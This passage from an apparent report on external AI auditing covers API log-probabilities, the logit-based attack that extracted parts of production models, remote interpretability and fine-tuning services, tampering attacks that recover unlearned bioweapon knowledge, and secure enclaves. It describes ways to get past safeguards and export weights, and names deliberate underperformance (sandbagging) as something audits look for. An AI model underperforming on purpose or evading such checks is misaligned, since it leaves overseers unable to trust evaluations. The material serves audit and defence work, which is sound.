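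However, public APIs rarely allow the full calculation. Those that return log-probabilities usually give them only for the chosen token and a short list of likely alternatives, such as the top 20. Whether a rare token makes the list depends on the rest of the distribution. The dangerous token, with a probability of 0.0001, would make the list if the most likely token had a probability of 0.999, because at most ten tokens besides the top one could be at least that likely. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.9, hundreds of others could rank above the dangerous one. The auditor also has to prefill the opening words of the rare answer, which not every API permits.

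Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, complicate the calculation further. The probability of an answer is then a sum over every possible chain of thought r, P(answer) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(answer | r), but the log-probabilities of one final answer give P(answer | r) for only a single r. The auditor therefore has to sample many chains of thought and average the probabilities. This is still less noisy than counting dangerous answers if most chains leave some chance of one. If only one unusual line of reasoning leads to the dangerous answer, the auditor has to keep sampling until that line appears, and the probabilities save little sampling.

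### Why developers restrict logits

Developers have a security reason to limit this output, because logits reveal information about the weights. The last step of a forward pass is z = Wh, where z holds the logits, h is the last token's hidden vector and W is a fixed matrix. In the example model, W has 128,000 rows and 8,192 columns. The prompt changes only h, so every possible z is a weighted sum of the same 8,192 columns.

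For example, if a model has a width of two, a vocabulary of four tokens, and a matrix W with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1), the hidden vector (a, b) produces the logits (a, b, a + b, 2a − b). One prompt might give (3, 1, 4, 5) and another (1, 2, 3, 0). The logits for any later prompt are a weighted sum of those two. Someone who sees only logits can therefore find that no more than two sets are linearly independent and conclude that the model has a width of two.

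In general, let the columns of Q be the logits for n prompts and the columns of H be the hidden vectors that produced them. Then Q = WH, where W is the matrix that maps hidden vectors to logits, so the rank of Q (its number of independent columns) cannot exceed the model's width. When n is greater than the width, the rank normally equals the width. The collected logits also determine W, except for multiplication by an unknown square matrix. In the example model, W contains about 1.05 billion numbers, or 1.5 per cent of the weights.

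Carlini, Paleka and colleagues turned this argument into a working attack on commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). With OpenAI's permission, they ran it on five of the company's models, and OpenAI confirmed the widths they found.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
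| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

They extracted the matrix only from ada and babbage, and later deleted the data. OpenAI asked them not to publish the widths of the two gpt-3.5 models. However, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness and estimated a width of about 4,096 for another version of gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). Their raw measurement was between 4,600 and 4,650, but they suspected that some faulty outputs had inflated it, and chose 4,096 because developers usually set widths to powers of two.

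The attack did little direct damage. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it past the final layer, because the layers below are not linear. They also saw no immediate practical use for the matrix they had extracted. The result was notable because nobody had previously extracted precise information about the parameters of a deployed transformer.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them about the attack. It relied on logit bias, which lets customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, and cost about a tenth as much when customers could also see log-probabilities. The researchers proposed blocking requests that use both logit bias and log-probabilities, among other defences. They also considered adding noise to the logits, which would make the logits less useful to everyone, including auditors.

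OpenAI imposed a similar restriction in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with "echo", an option that repeats the prompt in the output. The combination had let customers see the probability of text they had written themselves, which auditors need to score an answer the model rarely gives.

Logits also contain information about the input that the answer doesn't mention. *What do your logits know?* (2026) tested how much of this an ordinary API user could recover.

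Probes trained on only the top 20 logits did better than chance at predicting attributes that the prompt had not asked about, even with as few as 100 data points. An auditor could use these logits for a weak form of probing without access to activations, although probes on the best layer's activations were more accurate.

### What the public APIs return in late 2026

Auditors often get no probabilities from the newest reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run without reasoning, so they return no log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, and the restriction does not apply to them in that mode. But an auditor who measures probabilities with reasoning off is testing a mode that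 may behave differently from the one customers use. A user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces the restriction back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

The setting may not work even where an API accepts it. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, developers tested earlier models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 produced a server error when asked for more than one. GPT-5.4 later returned 20, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

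OpenAI's rule for requests with reasoning also removes two sampling controls, temperature and top_p. Temperature sets how often the software picks less likely tokens, and top_p excludes the least likely ones. One developer in the GPT-5.2 thread reported that the API had previously rejected any top_p value except 0.98. At that setting, the software draws only from the most likely tokens that together make up 98 per cent of the probability. A dangerous answer that starts with a token outside this group would never appear, even in a million samples, but could appear under other settings.

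Google introduced log-probabilities on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) says the feature shows scores for the chosen token and its top alternatives. Customers have since reported unreliable support on Google's developer forum. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, users wrote that the Gemini 2.5 models had stopped returning log-probabilities around 24 October, without any announcement they could find. *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reports that the feature stopped working on the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro from one day to the next. A later post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return no log-probabilities, although the older 2.5 Flash does. These posts describe individual customers' experiences and do not establish Google's policy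 for every model.

Chains of thought are also hard to obtain. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes encrypted reasoning items that customers cannot read but can send back with a later request so that the model can reuse its reasoning. Two of the three display settings for reasoning on Anthropic's API return an empty reasoning field, though one of these two adds short progress updates that some models write between tool uses. These updates may help a customer follow a task, but an auditor looking for signs of deliberate underperformance needs the reasoning itself.

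### What evaluator accounts add

A developer can give selected evaluators an account with fewer restrictions on the same API. The most useful additions, all of which Charnock and colleagues include in AL1, are a helpful-only version of the model (one without harmlessness training), the option to switch off safety classifiers, and the raw chain of thought.

Classifiers can hide what a model is able to do. On GPT-5.6, OpenAI runs classifiers for cyber and biological misuse while the model is writing, and these can block an answer or pause it for several seconds. If a model solves 60 of 100 hacking exercises and a classifier blocks 40 of the solutions, an auditor with a public account would record a score of 20. That score describes the protected product, but an attacker who gets around the classifier has a model that scores 60. An evaluator who can switch the classifier off can measure both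 scores, and therefore how much protection the classifier provides. Similarly, a helpful-only model lets an evaluator distinguish refusal from inability.

Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator with one of these accounts could use a helpful-only model in a cyberattack, and that attackers would benefit if details of how to get past the classifiers leaked. The accounts hardly change the risk to the weights, since the evaluator still receives only text.

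### Rate limits, silent changes and substituted models

Practical problems can spoil an API audit even when the API offers every output the auditor needs. The most obvious is a rate limit, which caps the number of queries in a given period. At 1,000 queries a day, an auditor would need a month to collect 30,000 samples, enough to see a 1-in-10,000 answer about three times. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Limits on log-probabilities can be far tighter. A Gemini user in *Get logprobs at output token level* reached the daily maximum after three requests.

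A model can also change during the audit or soon after it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that changes to a model, its surrounding software or its users' behaviour can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change, and they want automated monitoring of API behaviour to detect such changes.

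A model's name is not enough to identify its version. OpenAI routes requests for "gpt-5.6" to gpt-5.6-sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a default snapshot (the version customers get unless they choose another) with no date in its name. If OpenAI updated the model without changing that name, an auditor could detect the change only from the model's behaviour.

An auditor needs many samples to detect a change in a model from text alone. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 90 to 85 per cent requires nearly 700 answers from before the change and as many from after it, and smaller shifts require far more.

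The rank argument offers a more sensitive test. Each model's logits lie in a subspace fixed by its final matrix, and Finlayson and colleagues propose using that subspace as a signature. They tested this on Pythia-70M, a small open model with many published intermediate versions. An output from training step 120,000 fitted the subspace of that version but not those of the versions just before and after it. If a model's logits change but the subspace stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the subspace also changes, the provider has probably retrained the final matrix too.

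Finlayson and colleagues estimated that finding the signature of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost between about $400 and $2,700 through an API with log-probabilities. They argued that providers should keep such access open because it lets customers check for unannounced updates. But this check needs much the same data as the attack on the final matrix, so restricting logits to stop the attack also prevents auditors from running the check.

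An auditor may also be querying a different model from the one the public uses. The API's response can include a model name, but the developer's server supplies it and could route the auditor's account to a safer version. A subtler difference may come from quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run. At four bits per weight instead of 16, the example model shrinks from 140 GB to 35 GB, and its behaviour may shift slightly. Carlini and colleagues describe four or eight bits as typical for large production models, so an audit of a full-precision copy may not apply exactly to the product.

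Auditors could not always tell from log-probabilities whether a model had been updated. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API could return slightly different probabilities for the same query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. A small discrepancy could therefore come from the hardware, a quantised copy or an update.

An ordinary API gives the auditor no proof of which model answered. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits and consider the top two not yet feasible. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. One partial remedy is attestation, in which an enclave's hardware signs a report of the software it is running.

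## Remote services that run probes, gradients and fine-tuning

A public API runs the same fixed program for every customer, taking in a prompt and returning an answer. A server could also run the auditor's own instructions, such as recording the activations at layer 40 or training on a set of examples, and return only the results. Some services already let researchers read and change a model's internals during a forward pass, and others let them train the model. The most flexible services of each kind are good evidence that these techniques can run remotely, but they host open-weight models, which anyone can download, so they have never had to keep a model's weights secret.

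### A request to the National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a free research service funded by the US National Science Foundation. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, Northeastern University developed it with the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, whose Delta cluster supplies the hardware. Users write experiments with nnsight, an open-source library that extends PyTorch, a standard package for building neural networks.

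*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) gives a small example with Llama 3.1 8B. Given the prompt "The truth is the", the experimenter sets three neurons in layer 16 to 10 at the last token. This makes the model reverse the meaning of its output, for instance writing "lie" instead of "truth".

On the experimenter's computer, nnsight loads a skeleton of the model, with the structure of every part but no weights. The experimenter writes ordinary PyTorch code as if the whole model were there. The library records the operations without running them and can check that their dimensions fit together, which catches many mistakes before the request reaches the server. It then turns the recording into an intervention graph, a list of operations with links to the places in the model where they apply. Some links copy a value out of the model for the experimenter's code to use, and others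 put a value back in. In the example, one link puts the number 10 into three positions.

The library sends this graph to NDIF as a text file. A model as large as Llama 3.1 405B occupies many chips, each holding a slice of the weights, so NDIF passes the whole graph to all of them. The chips run the forward pass and carry out the experimenter's operations at the marked points. At layer 16 they overwrite the three values, and the later layers use the altered values. The experimenter receives only the values that the code marked for saving, in this case the model's output.

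The graph must not contain loops. An experimenter cannot set layer 16 using a value from layer 40 of the same pass, because layer 40 depends on layer 16. The experimenter can instead save the value in one pass and use it in a second.

Running the experimenter's code beside the model avoids a lot of network traffic. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, which spreads a model's layers over computers that its users contribute. To change an activation in Petals, a user has to download the hidden states, edit them and upload them. On a network that carried about 60 MB per second, the two systems took similar amounts of time to run a model normally, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment changed activations. At that speed, the 164 MB of activations for the deception probe would arrive in about three seconds, while the 16 TB for one layer's SAE would take about three days.

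### Techniques, models and hardware on NDIF

An auditor can express all seven techniques in nnsight. The library exposes the inputs, outputs and gradients of every part of the model, which covers logits, probes, steering and gradient-based searches for inputs that cause failures. A request can also contain training loops and weight updates, so it can train an SAE on activations that never leave the server, or fine-tune the model itself. Other programmers have built simpler tools on top of nnsight, such as lmprobe. Its user names a model, chooses a layer and supplies positive and negative prompts, and the software fits the probe. lmprobe's *Remote Execution* shows an example with Llama 3.1 70B. The developers warn that they have not fully tested the remote option.

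Hardware limits what a user can do in practice. In mid-2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed one machine with eight H200 chips and six machines with four A40 chips each. Each H200 has 141 GB of memory, which gives the largest machine 1.13 TB. Full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-weight model with Adam needs 1.1 TB before counting activations, so the job would probably run out of memory even if it had the whole machine. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives 128 GB, which two H200s could hold comfortably. A user who wants to train a larger model can attach a LoRA adapter instead. A post on PyTorch's developer forum, *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, gives this as an example of a change that a remote request can make.

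NDIF marked Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", which appears to mean they are already running. It marked Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek R1 as "warm". The H200 machine could not hold these two larger models at once at their usual precision. All four models came out in 2024 or January 2025. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* adds OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B and says users can deploy models on demand, including checkpoints from partway through training. An auditor could use these checkpoints to find when in training a flaw appeared.

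Sharing a loaded model mainly saves loading time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed the same intervention on models of 125 million to 66 billion weights, once on a dedicated machine and once through NDIF. On the dedicated machine, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. NDIF had already loaded its models, so users waited only for communication, which took about as long for a large model as for a small one. Remote runs were faster for models with at least 3 billion weights. The service is free, but users need a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Anyone may run the software on their own hardware.

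### Locking the service down for a closed model

NDIF does not host closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this a key limitation, but consider it technically feasible for companies to offer the same access while keeping their weights secret. Anthropic, a closed developer, has run a similar internal system called Garçon, which dates from 2021 or earlier and let its researchers inspect and customise large models on a remote cluster. Because its users were Anthropic's own staff, Garçon did not have to protect the weights from them in the way a service for outsiders would.

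NDIF's existing protections mostly protect its users. Each experimenter works with a copy of the parameters, so one person's edits do not affect another's results. A secret model needs to be protected from users, because a user who can read a copy of the weights could save it.

An auditor who is blocked from reading the weights directly could still reconstruct a weight matrix from its matched inputs and outputs. An auditor who can write activations could also choose the inputs. If the input is 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else, the output is the first column of the matrix. Gradients also reveal the matrix, because the gradient of one output with respect to the input is a row of it. A developer can't remove these permissions without also blocking ordinary steering and gradient work.

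*Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024), by one of NDIF's developers, proposes capping the service's total output so tightly that copying a very large model would take the combined bandwidth of all users for many months. An attentive host would notice the copying long before it finished. Contracts would also forbid users from extracting weights. Bau expects legitimate users to manage with small downloads because they can do nearly all of their work on the server.

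For the example model, a cap that makes copying its 140 GB take six months would let all users together download about 770 MB a day. The activations for the deception probe would use a fifth of one day's allowance, and a finished SAE of 2.1 GB would take almost three days to download. The raw activations for training that SAE would take nearly 60 years, so the training has to happen on the server. Auditors who share the service would compete for the allowance even if they exported only finished tools.

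A cap on volume also has weaknesses. The user's code runs on the server, so it could quantise the weights to four bits before sending them, which would cut the six months to about six weeks. It could send a single 134 MB matrix in a little over four hours. Losing one matrix may do little harm, but a developer who wants to prevent it must also restrict the kind of output, for instance by returning a probe's scores but not raw activations. The cap works better for larger models because it can be higher. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 TB, so a six-month cap would allow about 11 GB a day.

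The developer can check the intervention graph before a request runs. The graph is a list of known operations, so software can look for any that save parameters or return too many numbers. NNsight's documentation also includes a whitelist of the Python modules that remote code may use. Garçon, by comparison, ran whatever code a researcher wrote, so for safety each user needed a separate copy of the model.

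But a developer who inspects the graph also learns how the audit works, so a neutral host might suit both sides. Bau suggests that some providers in a future network act as disinterested third parties, starting with the National Science Foundation's service. He has in mind companies that do not want to show their fine-tuning data to a model developer who may compete with them, but the same argument applies to an auditor's probes. The developer would then have to trust the host with its weights, which moves the risk of theft to another organisation.

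The skeleton model is another problem because it contains the number of layers and the size of each, and OpenAI has treated even a model's width as secret. A developer could give auditors a list of named access points instead, but the length of any activation vector they received would still reveal the width.

Developers would also have to adapt the software that runs their models, because serving engines are built for speed and offer little access to internals. *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that adds this access to vLLM, a widely used open-source engine. In one test, a detector for malicious instructions read the attention values of an 8-billion-weight model. This raised the running time from 1.060 to 1.072 seconds, whereas using a language model as the detector raised it to 1.153. In another test, on Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini model, a steered run took 2.712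 seconds with the plug-in and about 25 seconds in ordinary research software, while an unsteered run took 2.672 seconds. These are IBM's own demonstrations on small models, and they cover only forward passes. Backward passes would need further changes, because an engine that only generates text discards the activations that a gradient requires.

### Fine-tuning APIs and Tinker

Some developers sell fine-tuning of closed models as an ordinary product. The customer uploads a file of examples and perhaps chooses a few settings, the developer trains a private version of the model on the examples, and the customer queries that version through the usual API. The developer controls the loss and the training method, and never shows the customer the gradients or the changed weights.

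This is enough for some important tests. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which as few as 10 training examples removed GPT-3.5's safeguards. But an auditor has to submit such examples to run this kind of test, and a company that screens its customers' training files would try to block them. Charnock and colleagues therefore list "unfiltered fine-tuning" among the forms of access evaluators should get at the grey-box level.

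Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives users much more control. When it launched in October 2025, it supported open-weight models of up to 235 billion weights, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025). Thinking Machines says the supported models now range from one billion to more than a trillion weights. The user writes a short program that runs on a laptop, and the company's servers handle the heavy computation and any hardware failures.

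The program consists mainly of four calls, which the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* describes. The first, forward_backward, sends a batch of examples and the name of a loss function to the server, which computes and stores the gradients. The second, optim_step, uses those gradients to update the trainable weights. The third, sample, returns text from the model in its current state, and the fourth saves that state so that training can resume later. An auditor who suspects sandbagging could run 100 test questions after each training step to see whether the ability appears at once, as expected if the model already had it, or builds up slowly.

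Users get few numbers back during training. A package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, offers the same kind of training calls, and its sample output includes the total loss and the average size of the gradient. From these, a user can judge whether training is going well but can learn almost nothing about individual weights.

Users can also supply a loss of their own. Tinkex, an independent client for Tinker, includes an example that calculates part of the gradient on the user's side and sends it to the server. The chain rule makes this possible. Let ℓₜ be the log-probability of token t and θ the trainable weights. Then

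∂L/∂θ = Σₜ (∂L/∂ℓₜ) × (∂ℓₜ/∂θ).

The first factor depends only on the auditor's loss and the log-probabilities, so the auditor can calculate it without seeing the model. The second requires the server to run a backward pass through the network. Suppose the auditor wants the model to prefer a correct answer A, with a log-probability of −12, to a deliberately poor answer B, with −10. A common loss is L = −log σ(ℓ_A − ℓ_B), where σ again maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Its derivative with respect to each token's log-probability is −0.88 for tokens in A and +0.88 for tokens in B. The client sends these numbers, one per token, and the server uses them to work out how to change the weights. The server doesn't need the loss formula, but it does receive the training examples.

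This division of labour would suit a closed model fairly well, since the base weights and full gradients stay on the server. It supports fewer techniques than NDIF. None of the four calls reads or writes activations, so an auditor could not use them for probing, steering or training an SAE. They also don't return gradients with respect to the input, which gradient-based attacks require.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

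Tinker offers only LoRA, which limits how far training can change the model. Full fine-tuning can turn a weight matrix W into any other matrix of the same size, whereas LoRA can only produce W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W has 8,192 rows and columns and the rank is 16, then B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so BA can respond to at most 16 independent directions in its input, whatever the training examples contain.

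Rank-16 LoRA, applied to every weight matrix in the layers of Llama 3 70B, trains about 207 million numbers, or 0.3 per cent of the total. At 16 bytes each, these need 3.3 GB on top of the 140 GB for the fixed weights, compared with 1.1 TB for full fine-tuning. LoRA also suits a shared service because many users can each attach an adapter of about 400 MB to a single copy of the model, whereas each full fine-tune is a separate 140 GB model.

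Whether LoRA is enough for an audit depends on what the auditor wants to find out. Bringing out an ability that earlier training has suppressed may take only a small adjustment, because the knowledge is still in the weights. Teaching a model a large body of new material may take more than an adapter can hold. A successful LoRA run shows that a suppressed ability can be recovered, because the auditor has seen the model perform the task. A failed run is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the examples may be unsuitable, or the necessary change may not fit into the adapter.

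Thinking Machines believes that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning for many uses. However, the company sells only LoRA fine-tuning, and its customers mostly want to improve a model at a task, so auditors have reason to look for evidence from work like theirs. Che and colleagues, for example, used both LoRA and full fine-tuning to recover knowledge that earlier training had tried to remove.

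### What tampering reveals about other attacks

Che and colleagues studied whether an auditor can learn something about how a model would respond to prompt-only attacks by tampering with its weights or activations. Their main experiments concern unlearning, training that aims to delete particular knowledge from a model without harming its other abilities. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B to remove biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They saved eight versions from each method and added one model from earlier work, for a total of 65.

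They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks and measured success with a multiple-choice biology test, on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Five attacks changed only the input, using methods that included gradient-based searches, automated rewriting of prompts and a prompt written by a person. The other six tampered with the model: two perturbed its input vectors or middle-layer activations, one deleted less important weights, and three fine-tuned it. One "benign" fine-tuning attack used ordinary encyclopaedia text. The other two used biology papers, one with LoRA and one changing all the weights. Each attack had to work on any question, so it could not succeed by forcing a particular answer.

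Fine-tuning undid most of the unlearning. The original model scored 70 per cent, which fell to 26 per cent after unlearning with representation rerouting, the method that best balanced removing the targeted ability with keeping the others. The best input attack raised the score to 28 per cent, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66 per cent. Across the best version from each of the eight methods, the average score was 32 per cent under the strongest input attack and 61 per cent under the strongest tampering attack. Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples raised the score by over 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

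The attack probably revealed what the model still knew rather than teaching it biology, because one step is very little training and even after the best tampering attack no model scored more than a point above the original 70 per cent. Only one method, TAR, resisted well, but its models had become so bad at writing fluent text that this hardly counts in its favour.

Fine-tuning also gave a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve. For each model, Che and colleagues compared the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five input attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a private attack that the researchers who did the unlearning had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65. An auditor who fine-tunes a model and recovers little therefore has fairly good grounds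 to expect that prompts will recover little too. But a successful fine-tuning attack can greatly overstate the danger of a model that users can reach only through prompts, because the gap between the two kinds of attack averaged 29 percentage points.

Milder forms of tampering better predicted which models would be vulnerable to prompt attacks. Success under perturbed activations, deleted weights and benign fine-tuning correlated with success under the five input attacks. The correlations were weaker for the Institute's private attack, and Che and colleagues identify only deleted weights and benign fine-tuning as still clearly related to it. Auditors could run the benign fine-tuning test through a commercial API without special permission, because the encyclopaedia text it uses would pass the API's filter.

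Including tampering attacks improved prediction modestly. Che and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to predict the worst result from any input attack. With four other input attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77. Allowing tampering attacks among the four raised it to 0.83, which increased the share of variation explained from about 59 to 69 per cent. The 65 models are also less varied than 65 independently trained models would be, since they all descend from one 8-billion-weight model and most come in groups of eight from the same training run.

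In a smaller experiment on nine models trained to resist harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to beat input attacks. Nine models were too few to establish whether the success of tampering predicted the success of ordinary input attacks, but it correlated well with the success of a commercial multi-turn attack.

In the study, LoRA and full fine-tuning often produced different results on the same model, and the figure of 64 out of 65 uses the better result for each model. An auditor who has only LoRA, as on Tinker, therefore cannot assume it would succeed as often. The choice of examples also matters. In the UK AI Security Institute's later sandbagging game, training models to stop refusing harmful requests recovered no hidden capability, but a single demonstration of the right task did recover it.

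### Fine-tuning access to closed models

Outsiders have fine-tuned closed models mainly as customers. The GPT-3.5 experiment is one case, and Charnock and colleagues mention that Microsoft's Azure platform has offered fine-tuning of GPT-4o. They consider fine-tuning access especially useful to auditors when customers can also fine-tune the model, because the auditor then tests what a malicious customer could do. As of January 2026, they knew of no such precedent for white-box access, which includes gradients and custom losses.

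A commercial account normally gives access to a released model with its safeguards in place, while an evaluator may want to fine-tune an unreleased checkpoint with no filter on the training data. An evaluator who does this learns which examples defeat the safeguards, so the access carries the same risks of leaks and misuse as a helpful-only account. Charnock and colleagues add that the company risks embarrassment if the evaluator publicly reports alarming behaviour in a version no customer can use.

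They think companies can manage these risks with safeguards from other industries. An evaluator could sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive an account that covers only the necessary operations and expires automatically. The company could also keep an audit trail of who connected and what they did. The level of detail matters to the auditor, because a trail that includes the training file reveals the test. A record that someone ran 16 training steps on Tuesday protects the company without revealing much.

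## A sealed enclave and the double-blind test of a Gemini model

The training file passes through the developer's servers even if the developer's audit trail leaves it out, as does every prompt an auditor sends to an API. Some developers offer zero data retention, a promise not to store a customer's inputs and outputs. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne object in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that nobody outside the developers knows whether they apply this option to evaluations, or whether an evaluator could verify it.

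They define the underlying problem with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. Likewise, P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. If P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty, the two parties have a mutual privacy problem. Activations and architectural details belong to the first overlap. Test questions can fall in the second even if the owner doesn't want to read them, because the owner may have to watch what the evaluator sends to check that the evaluator stays within agreed limits.

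Bucknall and colleagues illustrate the danger with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in some cars detected the official test from signs such as speed and steering-wheel position, and weakened the emission controls at all other times. An AI developer wouldn't need a detector, because it usually knows when a test is taking place. To guard against such leaks, the maintainers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of problems and kept their fully private set away from commercial APIs.

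Letting the developer watch could improve an audit. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic's staff concluded that they could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues accept this, but would rather give auditors more access and information, even if the auditors then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows. Others want evaluations to be open to public scrutiny. To address this, Bucknall and colleagues suggest a body that accredits evaluators, which could judge a test's quality without showing the test to the developer.

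A neutral intermediary who sees everything could protect both sides, but the developer would have to give up some control over the process. An enclave replaces the intermediary with hardware.

### How an enclave works

The operator of an ordinary server can read everything in its memory and can claim to run one program while running another. An enclave guards against both. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) traces the two protections to secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

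The first protection is memory encryption. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave writes to main memory. An administrator who looks at that memory sees only encrypted data, and the key disappears when the enclave stops. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the hardware also disables breakpoints, traces and other debugging features, which would let an outsider monitor or alter the program. Language models also need graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Nvidia's H100 therefore has a protected mode and its own attestation system, and it exchanges encrypted data with the main processor.

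The second protection starts with measurement. A hash function H turns any file into a short string, and even a small change to the file changes the string. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before running it, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. In a common scheme, each step updates a running value, mₖ = H(mₖ₋₁ ‖ H(layer k)), where ‖ joins two strings. The final value depends on every layer, so altering a single line of the evaluation script would change it.

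The auditor then requests an attestation report and includes a random number in the request. The chip signs a report containing the measurements, the random number and a public key that the enclave generated at startup. The random number proves that the report is new. The public key lets the auditor open an encrypted connection that ends inside the measured software.

Before sending any data, the auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with the expected values. To work out those values independently, the auditor needs reproducible builds, in which the same source code always produces an identical file. The auditor, or someone the auditor trusts, can then build the software and hash it. Without reproducible builds, the auditor knows the enclave is running some fixed software but not which software. Even in the best case, the auditor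 cannot inspect the code of the lowest layers, because chip makers do not publish their microcode.

A valid report doesn't show that the code is harmless. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that a program which sends all its data to another server destroys confidentiality without breaking the encryption. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave.) An operator can also change a program's behaviour without changing the hash if the program reads a setting that the measurement doesn't cover. Somebody therefore has to read the code and its settings before approving them.

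Two parties who distrust each other can share an enclave if both approve its code. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with the textbook case of two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. Each reads the program, checks the attestation report and sends in a balance. The program then returns the name of the richer one and shuts down.

In an audit, however, the code may be secret too, because the developer's inference code contains trade secrets and the evaluator's analysis code may reveal the test. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party black out portions of its code. Software then checks that the hidden portions call only functions on an agreed list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. No function on the list can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator's hidden code needs a stricter list than the developer's because the evaluator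 normally receives the results. For example, a function that returns its input unchanged makes no network connection, but the evaluator's code could use it to copy a weight matrix into the results, which would give the evaluator part of the model.

### A rehearsal with GPT-2

PySyft, an open-source library from the non-profit OpenMined, manages this exchange. The parties use it to submit code, review each other's submissions and approve a run. OpenMined first tried it with an H100 enclave in 2024, together with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. They used GPT-2, an old open model, in place of Anthropic's private model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the Institute's confidential questions.

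A researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of the model and the data, and both organisations reviewed and approved it. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that preparing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

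The pilot exposed some information that a real audit would need to hide. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the questions. The outside researcher could see the model's architecture, which mattered little for GPT-2 but would matter for a model whose width is a trade secret. Bucknall and colleagues also criticise the pilot for running only a benchmark.

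### The Gemini pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets, using its lightweight commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The first evaluator, the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used prompts that no model had ever processed. They came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

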